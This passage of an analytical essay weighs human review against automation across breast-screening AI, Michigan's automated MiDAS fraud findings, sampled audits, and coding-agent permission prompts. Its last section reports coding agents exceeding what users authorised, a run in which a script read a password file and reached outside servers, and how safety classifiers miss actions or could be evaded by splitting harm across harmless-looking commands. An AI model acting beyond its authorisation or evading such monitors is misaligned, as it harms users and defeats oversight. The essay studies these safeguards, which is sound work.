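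The researchers applied this strategy and standard double reading to the same 31,301 women. The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, too much to meet the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading. Both increases came almost entirely from ordinary digital mammography. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, detection and recalls stayed about the same.

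Both strategies ran side by side, so two radiologists also read every woman's images. No woman in Córdoba therefore depended on the software alone, and the trial could still measure what the software would have missed.

The extra recalls use up some of the time saved. Hovda and colleagues assume a radiologist needs an hour to assess each recalled woman, as long as sixty readings take. On those timings, the Córdoba strategy saves about 127 minutes of reading per 100 examinations but adds about 42 minutes of recall work, which cancels a third of the saving. If AI replaced one of the two readers for every examination, an increase in recalls of 1.7 percentage points would cancel all of it.

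The number of cancers a programme would miss depends on the share of examinations it leaves unread. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* used Norwegian records from 2004 to 2021, when two radiologists read every examination. The 70% of examinations that the software ranked as lowest risk contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers found at screening, or 1.8%. They also contained 34.5% of the interval cancers, but the two radiologists had not caught those either.

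Finding those 107 cancers took about 1.4 million readings, or 13,300 readings and some 220 hours per cancer. Across the whole programme, radiologists found a cancer every 340 readings. The second look at the safest examinations therefore takes far more reading per cancer found, though missing a cancer because no radiologist read the examination may be hard to defend, because in 12 of the 107 cases both radiologists had given a score above 2.

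Delegating more than 70% of the caseload to software misses more cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. The other 12.9% scored from 1 to 9, and MASAI had one radiologist read the scans in that range. If nobody had read them, the programme could have missed about one in eight of the cancers that radiologists find now. With a newer version, it would miss about one in fifteen. These figures come from different software and different women than the 1.8%, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the first two-thirds of the caseload is much safer to delegate than the next fifth.

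### What the remaining reader costs

When radiologists keep the key decisions, well under the full saving in readings survives. Full delegation to software would remove every human reading, so radiologists' reading time would no longer limit how many women could be screened. MASAI's arrangement removed 44% of readings and the Córdoba strategy 64%. An hour of a radiologist's reading therefore covers about 1.8 times as many women as before under MASAI's arrangement and 2.7 times as many under the Córdoba strategy.

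But a screening programme also has to take the images. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) gives costs for the UK's National Health Service (NHS) of £41 for taking the images, £25.11 in staff costs for each reading, and £5.91 for the AI. Of the AI cost, £2.02 is the licence and the rest pays for computing, governance and staff time. The table combines these figures with the reductions in reading above. Its last column repeats the calculation with a much lower cost per reading.

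| Arrangement | Human readings removed | Cost per examination at £25.11 a reading | Cost per examination at £1.50 a reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, no AI | 0% | £91 | £44 |
| One or two readers by risk score (MASAI) | 44% | £75 | £49 |
| One reader plus AI | 50% | £72 | £48 |
| Low-risk examinations unread (Córdoba) | 64% | £65 | £48 |
| AI only | 100% | £47 | £47 |

At £25.11 a reading, a programme with one reader plus AI keeps 43% of the savings that AI alone would bring. On the same budget, it screens 65% as many women as an AI-only programme would. MASAI's arrangement does slightly worse on both measures. The Córdoba strategy does better, keeping 59% of the savings and screening 72% as many women.

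The £25.11 looks too high, however, for a task that takes a minute. Hill and Roadevin use a salary of £113,962 for a radiologist. At that salary, a radiologist who read one examination a minute for seven hours a day, 180 days a year, would cost about £1.50 a reading before overheads. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* puts the cost at €2.70 a reading, based on a radiologist who costs €79 an hour and reads 29 women's examinations in that time. The UK figure also includes an allowance for arbitration, the British equivalent of the consensus meeting, but that could hardly explain the whole difference. Hill and Roadevin describe the £41 as already covering one reading, so their breakdown may count some of the work twice.

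At £1.50 a reading, dropping the last reader makes an examination only about 3% cheaper, and every arrangement with AI costs more than two readers without it. A programme facing these costs would have to adopt AI for its accuracy or because it can't find enough radiologists.

The result is similar for radiologists' working time. Hovda and colleagues calculate that Norwegian radiologists spend 15.7 person-years on screening, of which 6.5 go to reading and the rest to consensus meetings and recalled women. The same radiologists also see patients with symptoms, so reading is only 9% of all their work. Replacing one reader with AI would save 4.5% of their total time, and replacing both would save 9%. They could therefore do about 95% as much work with one human reader as with none. For screening alone, the figure is 74%.

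Hill and Roadevin's own results cover a woman's whole life from the age of 50, including treatment for any cancer. AI alone saves £160 per woman invited and one reader plus AI saves £31, so using one reader plus AI keeps only 19% of the savings. Yet the total cost per woman is £7,508 with AI alone and £7,637 with one reader plus AI, a difference of 1.7%. They multiply the AI-only saving by the number of women invited for the first time in a year and get £26 million. The same calculation for one reader plus AI gives about £5 million. The £21 million gap is about a tenth of the programme's annual spending of £199 million. They warn that this scales up a single age group, and it also depends on the doubtful cost of a reading.

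A national programme has no competitor for its patients, so a gap of this size doesn't threaten its survival. The pressure to automate further comes from the budget and a shortage of staff, since the UK has 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs. But Hovda and colleagues think that current European guidelines and the EU's AI Act allow AI to replace one reader at most, and that the rules might later permit it to read low-risk examinations alone.

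### Whether the remaining reader adds accuracy

The case for paying this cost depends on whether the person catches anything the software misses. In Hill and Roadevin's model, 1,535 of every 100,000 women die of breast cancer when AI reads alone and 1,506 when a person reads as well. The 29 deaths avoided cost about £443,000 each, at their price per reading. But the estimated health effect of AI alone ranges from a loss to a gain, so the person may add nothing. Standard double reading without AI leads to the most deaths, 1,545 per 100,000 women.

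Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied what people contribute at arbitration. They took old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and replaced the second human reader's verdict with that of Google's software. Where local rules called for arbitration, pairs of readers made a new decision. The researchers then compared the decisions with more than three years of follow-up. This method counts cancers that appeared long after the examination, so sensitivity looks low for both people and software.

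If the programme had recalled every woman flagged by either the first reader or the software, it would have caught 65.4% of the cancers and cleared 88.2% of healthy women. After arbitration, it caught 49.2% and cleared 96.8%. The people arbitrating therefore spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall but dismissed about 117 women with cancer, or one for every 33 recalls avoided. The final result was about as good as with two human readers, who caught 48.0% of the cancers and cleared 96.5% of healthy women.

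The software had flagged 93 of the dismissed cancers. Most of the women were diagnosed later, 28 between rounds and 52 at the next round, and a recall might not have revealed their cancers any earlier. Warren and colleagues knew the cancer's position in 84 cases. In 36 of these, the software had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators were right to doubt its reason for the recall. In 24, it had marked only the cancer, but the arbitrators still overruled it.

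So the people in this study mainly prevented false alarms, and they gave up some early detection to do so. Software working alone could also avoid false alarms by flagging fewer women, but the study didn't test this. Readings fell by half, but arbitrations rose by 53% because the software disagreed with the first reader more often than a second person did. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, but their counts give about a third if an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, as they assume.

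Research on how people use AI advice is less encouraging about the human contribution. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. On average, the predictions didn't improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent evidence although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone.

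Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar result in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis that pooled earlier experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to gain when the people were more accurate than the AI and to lose when the AI was more accurate. As AI improves, pairs should lose on more tasks.

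MASAI doesn't contradict this, because it compared a radiologist using AI with two radiologists working without it, and never with AI alone. In the meta-analysis, too, people paired with AI tended to do better than people working unaided. That is encouraging for a health service that wants to improve on its present screening. But estimating what a rival would gain by delegating fully requires the comparison with AI alone, which is less favourable to the human reader.

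How people and software combine their judgements may matter too. Agarwal's radiologists saw the AI's prediction and had to merge it with their own view. In the London study, the first reader gave a verdict without the software, and disagreements went to two other people. In the seven clinical studies in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026), clinicians commit to a diagnosis, then see the AI's answer, and then make the final decision. That order leaves a record of how often the AI changed someone's mind and whether the change was for the better.

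The software's accuracy without a human reader also varies from place to place. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, found that software has, on average, an 89% chance of ranking a random woman with cancer above a random woman without it. In a new programme, that figure could plausibly range from 73% to 96%. The review concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as a replacement for radiologists. A human reader is more useful when a programme's staff don't yet know where in that range their software falls.

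Radiologists may also accept more of the software's findings as they gain experience with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as they began to use AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the software reported. By the second year they rejected 12%, and each radiologist was reading nearly twice as many scans a month. Patient mortality didn't change.

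The radiologists may have learned which reports to trust, or they may have been checking less because of automation bias. Mortality is too insensitive a measure to distinguish these explanations, since most patients survive whether or not a radiologist corrects the software. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the software reported and others accepted nearly all of them, so the value of the human check depended heavily on the radiologist. To find out which group was right, the hospitals would have to trace the disputed scans to a confirmed diagnosis, as the Swedish researchers did when they waited two years for the interval cancers.

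## Benefit claims decided by software and audited by sample

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system accuse people of fraud, fine them and start collecting the money. For tens of thousands of people, the system did this without anyone looking at the case. The agency later reopened the cases and published how many of the findings were wrong, so there is an unusually good record of what can go wrong when a public body leaves decisions entirely to software.

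### How MiDAS found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live in October 2013, after the recession had left the state short of money. The state's unemployment insurance agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state auditor thought the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpaid benefits (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

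In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS handled suspected fraud. MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what people had said when they claimed benefits. Where the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who failed to answer within 10 days, or 14 by post, was found by default to have committed fraud. People who did answer picked from a list of options, and some options led to a fraud finding even if the claimant denied giving false information on purpose. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no means of assessing. It then sent out the fraud notices. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment and intercepted tax refunds. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages.

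Many of the disagreements came from a shortcut called income spreading. When the agency had only an employer's total for the quarter, it divided that total evenly over the weeks. Bridge Magazine described the case of Kevin Grifka, an electrician who earned $9,407 before a layoff and nothing for the rest of the quarter. Income spreading made it look as if he had earned $724 in each of the 13 weeks, including those when he had no work and claimed benefits.

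The consulting firm CSG had advised the agency to let the software recommend a decision and have an examiner make it. The agency chose to automate the decision instead. Fraud cases rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014.

Michigan's fraud penalty was four times the overpayment. The agency billed Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff in the federal case, $34,475, of which $7,095 was the alleged overpayment. Another claimant, Nancy DeRocco, lost more than $2,000 in tax refunds and then a quarter of each paycheck over an alleged overpayment of about $3,000. She filed for bankruptcy. Many people learned of the accusation only when their money was taken, because the agency had sent the notices to online accounts they had stopped checking once they found work.

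### What the state found when it looked again

Late in 2016 Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed 22,427 of the fraud findings and judged that 20,965 (93%) were not fraud (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). According to the agency's final figures, it reversed 85% of the findings in the 40,195 unappealed cases that software alone had resolved, and 44% of those in the 22,589 cases that had gone from the software to an investigator (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

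According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat, so they could still owe money after a reversal. The mistake was calling the overpayments fraud, which brought the fourfold penalty.

Decisions were wrong about half as often in the cases that an investigator handled as in the others. Some of that difference may reflect which cases the agency referred, since it didn't choose them at random. Even so, a 44% error rate is a poor result for human oversight. The court found that staff who decided cases could use the same decision rules as the software. Halfway through its review of the cases with some staff involvement, the agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that 72% of its reversals came from averaging wages over a quarter, a practice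 the U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed. An examiner who applied that rule would have made the same mistake as the software. CSG's plan might not have helped much, because examiners would have needed a manager's approval to overrule the software.

### Whether the saving survived

*Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees* (Wyant, 2012) reports that the agency expected to save $35 million a year from the layoffs, which left it with about 800 employees. This is the best available figure for savings on staff, but the layoffs came a year before MiDAS, and the agency attributed them to falling unemployment.

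Even if MiDAS gets credit for all of them, it saved about $64 million in the 22 months when it decided cases by itself. The system cost $47 million, and the state paid $20 million to settle a class action. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Those two costs alone come to $67 million.

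This calculation makes MiDAS look much better than it was in one way and somewhat worse in another, because the agency kept using the software after 2015. A narrower calculation covers only what examiners would have cost for the 40,195 cases that software decided alone. The layoffs saved about $81,000 per job, or $45 an hour for an 1,800-hour year. If a decision takes an examiner one to four hours, which is a guess, people could have decided all of those cases for $1.8 million to $7.2 million.

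| | Crediting MiDAS with every layoff | Crediting it only with the decisions examiners no longer made |
|---|---|---|
| Staff saving over 22 months | $64 million | $2 million to $7 million |
| Cost of the system | $47 million | Left out, as the agency needed new software anyway |
| Class-action settlement | $20 million | $20 million |
| Result | Loss of $3 million | Loss of $13 million to $18 million |

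On the narrower calculation, full delegation would have been worthwhile only if each decision had taken an examiner more than 11 hours. At one hour per case, the work would have occupied about 12 people at a time, or 1.5% of the agency's staff, and at four hours about 49, or 6%. The agency saved little by giving up human decisions, which fits the hopeful claim that people can keep the key decisions while losing little of the gain from automation.

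Neither column includes the $20.8 million in refunds, because the state was returning money it had taken. Both also leave out most of what claimants lost through bankruptcies, legal fees and unpaid bills, and the cost of the review, in which staff went through 62,784 cases, more than one and a half times the number the software had decided alone. The settlement covered about 3,200 people, according to Bridge Michigan, while the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) puts the number who received refunds at nearly 40,000.

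The agency's own accounts may have shown a gain. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the fund holding its penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, and links the growth to MiDAS. Some of those penalties were legitimate, and the four years probably began before MiDAS did, so the share that came from false findings is unknown. But the refunds equaled only about a fifth of the growth. A state agency doesn't compete for unemployed residents, but it can still have a reason to leave people out of the decisions if it collects the penalties and bears few of the costs of its errors.

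### What fixed rules can show about AI

MiDAS followed decision trees that the agency had written, and the court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Its error rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a current AI model would be wrong. A language model could read a claimant's explanation, notice that someone had worked for only part of a quarter, or ask the employer for weekly figures.

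Fixed rules have one advantage for oversight, because anyone can read them in advance. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had advised against the fraud trees and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the U.S. District Court's later opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. Nobody can read a trained model that way, so an agency using one would have to find the model's mistakes by looking at its decisions.

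The design of the process does carry over to AI. A discrepancy could lead to a fine and a seized tax refund without any step that required a person. The agency switched off the automatic findings in August 2015, after the system had been running for 22 months and staff had warned the director that it was finding fraud too often.

### Measuring errors with 480 claims

A small random sample would have exposed the problem much sooner, and the federal government already used random samples to check how states pay unemployment claims. *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology Evaluation* (Potter, Ziegler and colleagues, 2014) describes a programme that the Department of Labor has run since 1987 to estimate payment errors, find their causes and start corrections. Each week, states draw random samples of paid claims and of denied claims. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy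 Measurement Fact Sheet*, the ten states with the smallest workloads sample 360 paid claims a year, and the rest sample 480, or about nine a week.

Samples this small work because of how the margin of error behaves. If *p* is the error rate and *n* is the number of claims in a simple random sample, then 95% of the time the estimate will fall within this distance of the truth:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

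With a 10% error rate and 480 audited claims, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.09 / 480), or about 2.7 percentage points either way. The total number of claims doesn't appear in the formula. A small correction applies when the sample is a large part of the total, but even with only 10,000 claims to sample from, the margin is 2.6 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many audits.

Measurement is therefore an exception to Liang's argument that checking has to grow with the work. If each audit takes a full eight-hour day, a year's 480 audits take 3,840 hours, or the work of about two full-time staff, whether the state decides a hundred thousand claims or ten million. A large programme that keeps such an audit loses almost nothing compared with full delegation.

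Random selection matters more than sample size. The agency's first review covered more than 22,000 cases, yet its figure of 93% was eight points above the final 85%. If the agency sorted its cases the same way both times, which isn't certain, a random sample of 480 of the 40,195 cases would usually have come within about three points of the final figure.

A sample also has to cover the right decisions. If one decision in 200 were a fraud finding, a random sample of 480 decisions would include only two or three, too few to reveal even a very high error rate. The federal programme samples payments and denials, so it would probably have missed a fraud finding about a claim that closed years earlier. Michigan therefore needed a separate sample of its fraud findings.

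MiDAS produced about 420 findings a week on its own. A 1% sample would have been four a week, and at an 85% error rate there was an 89% chance that at least three of the first four were wrong. If the agency had checked them and stopped the system after a month, there would have been about 1,400 false findings instead of 34,000. Auditors would have had to contact claimants and employers, because reapplying the agency's decision trees would have given the same answers.

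### What a sample catches and what it misses

MiDAS was easy to catch because it was wrong most of the time, and in the same few ways. Mistakes that are rare and scattered are harder. If auditors check a random share *q* of all cases, and *b* of the cases are bad, the chance that they see at least one bad case is:

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*b*</sup>

If the software decides 300 cases wrongly and auditors check a random 1% of all cases, the chance that they find at least one of the errors is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 95%. But on average they find only three, and the other 297 go through. The audit therefore gives almost no protection to a person whom the software has wrongly accused, though it may lead the agency to fix the fault before it affects someone else.

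If the error rate doubled overnight from 10% to 20%, auditors checking nine cases a week would need a month or two to distinguish the rise from chance, and the software would keep deciding cases in the meantime.

Audits can also deter people, but not software. For a 1% chance of detection to make a deliberate wrong decision unprofitable, the fine has to be about 99 times the gain. It also has to be possible to penalize the people responsible. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), Chief Judge Sutton of a federal appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors because the four remaining claimants hadn't shown that the agency's procedures broke clearly established law.

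Sampled review therefore suits decisions that someone can reverse before they do much damage. Mistaken payments often qualify because the state can correct the amount later. A fraud finding qualifies only for the few weeks when it is still a notice, before deductions from the person's pay begin. Michigan could have delayed all collection until auditors had cleared that month's sample. Some of the debts went back to 2007, so a month's delay would have cost the state very little.

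### Why the exceptions take most of the hours

An agency that wants to protect each claimant has to have people review individual cases. Sending them only the doubtful cases reduces the labour, but *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) shows why it saves less than it seems to. The paper is about the reviews that large companies run before they buy or release software, but its accounting applies to any queue of cases.

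If software handles 80 of 100 cases that take people an average of one hour each, and passes the other 20 to a person, it may remove less than 80% of the work. Software tends to pass on the hard cases, and in Canale's example these took twice the average time even before automation. The 20 exceptions therefore account for 40 of the original 100 hours, and the 80 ordinary cases, at 45 minutes each, account for only 60.

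The exceptions may then take longer than before, for instance because a person has to work out what the software did and why it stopped. If they take 50% longer, they use 60 hours. People still work 60% of the original hours, even though software decides 80% of the cases. Full delegation would have saved all 100 hours, so this arrangement keeps 40% of the saving.

Checking the 80 ordinary cases reduces the labour saving further. A six-minute check on each adds eight hours and brings the total to 68. A 30-minute check on each would bring the total to 100 hours, and automation would save no labour.

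Canale's general formula, leaving aside any routine upkeep that people did before automation, is:

share of human work left = *φη* + (1 − *φ*)*μ* + corrections and upkeep

*φ* is the share of the original hours spent on the exceptions, *η* is the time they take now divided by the time they took before, and *μ* is the fraction of the old time that people still spend on ordinary cases. In the example, *φ* is 0.4 and *η* is 1.5, so the exceptions take 0.6 of the original hours, before any checking. If software picked its exceptions at random, *φ* would equal their share of the cases, 0.2. It is higher when harder cases are more likely to reach a person, which is the purpose of escalation. In the test on patient records, Claude Sonnet 5 had to pass about 30% of its cases to clinicians. If those took twice the average time, they would account for about 59% of the original hours.

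Canale also works through the example of an invented organisation with 140 full-time reviewers, where about 23% of cases go to people after automation. It then needs between 44 and 169 reviewers, depending on how long exceptions, checks and corrections take. The software handles the same share of cases throughout, so a manager can't tell from that share whether automation will save labour or add to it. These illustrations use made-up inputs, and Canale has no measurements from a working organisation.

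Upkeep matters most where there are few cases. In another invented example, the software that handles one type of review needs 66 hours of support a month, whether there are five reviews or 95. Automation raises the human work by 45% at five reviews a month and cuts it by 7% at 95.

Canale counts hours of work wherever they occur, so moving work to another department saves nothing. In Michigan, much of the work that examiners no longer did moved to the appeals system. The backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to the state audit (FOX 17, 2016). Each hearing took a judge's time, and often a claimant's and a lawyer's, and the agency's savings figure did not account for any of those hours.

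## Coding agents that ask permission before acting

When a decision is irreversible, an organisation can make the AI wait for a person's approval. The best evidence on this arrangement comes from software development, where people use AI agents most.

### How a coding agent asks

A coding agent is a language model attached to a program that can act on a developer's computer. The developer types a request, such as fixing a bug. The model answers with a *tool call*, an instruction to read a file, edit one or run a command. The program carries out the instruction and passes the result back, and the model chooses its next tool call. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes or asks a question, or the developer interrupts it.

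Developers can choose which of the agent's actions need their approval. With *permission prompts*, the program waits for the developer's approval before making a tool call. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that, by default, Anthropic's Claude Code could read files in its starting folder but needed approval to edit a file or run a command. *Automatic approval* removes the prompts for commands the developer has listed, or for everything.

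A *sandbox* is a workspace where the agent can write only to one folder and reach only approved internet addresses, so it can work without asking. But according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, developers have to configure each new capability, and a task that needs wider network access breaks the isolation. Anthropic's *auto mode* instead uses a second AI model, called a classifier, to check tool calls and block those that look dangerous.

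### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and data from Claude Code, including about 500,000 sessions in one analysis. Both datasets are from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers couldn't read customers' records for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them and checked its labels against internal data where possible.

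Claude classified 0.8% of the customers' tool calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It classified 73% of all the calls as having some human involvement. That figure is probably an upper limit, because the researchers' checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for calls on the simplest tasks and 67% for calls on complex ones. Approving each step gets less practical as the number of steps grows.

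Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action.

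Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who disliked the tool never reached 750 sessions, so the comparison partly reflects who kept using it. An interruption also differs from an approval as a safeguard, because the agent may already have acted. Interrupting is good enough for a file edit, which the developer can undo, but it may come too late to stop an email.

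### A thousand actions

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions on a large task and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one. Approving all of them takes 8 hours and 20 minutes. If the agent asks only about the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible, the person approves eight, which takes four minutes.

To compare this with full delegation, suppose also that the AI needs five seconds per action. An agent that never asks finishes in 83 minutes. One that asks about everything needs 583 minutes, so retained throughput is 14%. One that asks only about irreversible actions needs 87 minutes, so retained throughput is 95%. When an expert reviewed every office document, retained throughput never rose above 4%.

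But the 0.8% average leans towards work with few irreversible steps, because nearly half of the sampled tool calls came from software engineering, and sampling by tool call gives extra weight to agents that make many small edits in a row. If a customer service agent sent a message with every third action, a person would have to approve 333 of the 1,000 actions. That would take 2 hours and 47 minutes and reduce retained throughput to 33%.

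Thirty seconds may also be too short for these actions. Someone approving a change to a live database should find out what it deletes and whether a backup exists. If each of the eight approvals took ten minutes, the total would be 80 minutes and retained throughput would be 51%.

### Picking out the eight

The arithmetic depends on reliably separating the eight irreversible actions from the other 992. If Claude's count were wrong and there were really 16, the person would spend eight minutes instead of four, with little effect on speed. But if the same undercount happened while an agent was working, the agent would take eight irreversible actions without asking anyone.

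Auto mode is the most thoroughly documented attempt at this sorting, although its classifier has the slightly different aim of catching dangerous actions that the user hasn't authorised. Tools that only read or search run without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder, because developers can undo those edits with version control. Most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), go to the classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that favours blocking. If the result is to block, it reasons about the action before making a final decision.

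Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The quick pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two passes together wrongly blocked 0.4%. In the example, that means 84 false alarms after the quick pass and four after both. Handling all 84 would take people 42 minutes, ten times as long as the real approvals.

The second pass also lets more of the dangerous actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.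 A list of irreversible commands wouldn't solve this, because one user may ask for a command that would be disastrous for another.

Commands can also do things that their text doesn't reveal. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command meant to delete old build files and rebuild a program. A settings file in the project determines what the command deletes, which can be files that the computer can regenerate in one project and the source code in another. A classifier that sees only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

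Wu and colleagues built Caper, which first runs each command in a sandbox, records what changed, and gives that record to an AI approver. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. They tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking request triggered a tool that destroyed files, and on 102 "safe twins" with the same request and a harmless tool. With auto mode's classifier, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Replacing only the classifier with Caper reduced that share to 6.9%. On a broader set of 682 tasks, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The tests of both the classifier and Caper used a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the judge, so these aren't the failure rates of Claude Code as Anthropic ships it.

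Caper also raised few false alarms, stopping 2% of the safe twins when it ran inside Claude Code and 1% in Wu and colleagues' own setup. Without the record of effects, the same approver stopped 61.8% of the safe twins, which would overwhelm anyone who had to handle the refusals.

A machine check takes time too. Caper's approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, so 1,000 commands would add 53 minutes to the 83 minutes of work in the example, lowering throughput to 61%. Human approval would add only four minutes. However, the machine check uses no labour, and a rival that wanted the same protection would lose the time as well.

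Agents sometimes stop at dangerous steps without being forced to. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested several coding agents. In 15 runs, Claude Code faced a route that would have destroyed data. It asked a person in 11 of them and destroyed data in none. This is encouraging, but 15 runs are few. An agent that destroyed data 18% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of destroying none in 15 runs.

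### Harm made of reversible steps

Asking people to approve only irreversible actions works if the harm happens during those actions and people can see it then. But some harm builds up earlier. In one run that Wu and colleagues recorded, the agent ran a script whose name suggested a routine check of the project's components. The script read a file of passwords, then tried to connect to outside servers. Reading a file changes nothing, so a rule about irreversible actions would allow it. Sending the passwords out is irreversible, but by then a person might see only a request for network access from a familiar script.

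Harm can also come from a file already in the project. Anthropic designed its classifier to see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the contents of the files the agent reads, so that instructions hidden in a file couldn't influence its judgement. If the agent writes a harmful script and then runs it, the classifier can see both steps, but if the script was already there, it sees only the command that runs it.

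How often harm arises this way is unknown. Anthropic judged the customers' tool calls one at a time and couldn't reconstruct their sequences, so the 0.8% doesn't measure how many harmless-looking steps led to harm. Wu and colleagues note that an attacker might split a harmful change across several innocent-looking commands, and that neither of their task sets includes such an attacker.

Undoing damage afterwards gives limited protection. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, a system that shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it reverse them. In 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks the agent never reversed anything, and 33 of those ended in harm. On the broader set, harm was slightly more common with YoloFS than with no approval (21.2% against 19.7%), because the agent can't take back a password it has already sent.

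### An agent waiting for an absent person

The four-minute figure for approval also holds only if the person is at the screen. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) reports that the agent's frequent requests kept users from starting a large task and walking away. If the person is in meetings and takes 20 minutes to notice each of the eight requests, the wait adds 160 minutes to a task that would otherwise take 87. An agent left running overnight may do nothing until morning if it makes its first request at 10 pm.

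| Arrangement for 1,000 actions | Requests to a person | Person's time | Total time | Retained throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approvals | 0 | 0 | 83 min | 100% |
| Every action | 1,000 | 500 min | 583 min | 14% |
| The eight irreversible actions | 8 | 4 min | 87 min | 95% |
| The eight, plus the quick pass's 84 false alarms | 92 | 46 min | 129 min | 64% |
| The eight, with ten minutes' checking each | 8 | 80 min | 163 min | 51% |
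| The eight, each after a 20-minute wait | 8 | 4 min | 247 min | 34% |

Long waits are probably still unusual. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and in early 2026 only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. But the longest turns had nearly doubled in length in three months. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) writes that approval becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or developers run several at once.

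Auto mode is designed to keep the agent from waiting for approval. When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and the agent looks for a safer route. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is running without a screen where a person can respond, the program shuts down instead. Approval of irreversible actions has become exception-only escalation, and it is rarely needed. At Gusto, a payroll company, the classifier blocks an action in about 10% of sessions.

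The measured gain in output is smaller than the table might suggest. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of auto mode in its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests, which are finished sets of code changes submitted for review. If auto mode caused the whole difference, the other users complete 80% as many as auto mode users do. But keener or more skilled developers may have adopted it sooner. The 80% also doesn't measure how much output remains when people approve every action, because many users had already silenced most of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

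These users gave up oversight because the prompts were tiresome and the setting was easy to change, not because they were being outcompeted. Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

### How closely people read the prompts

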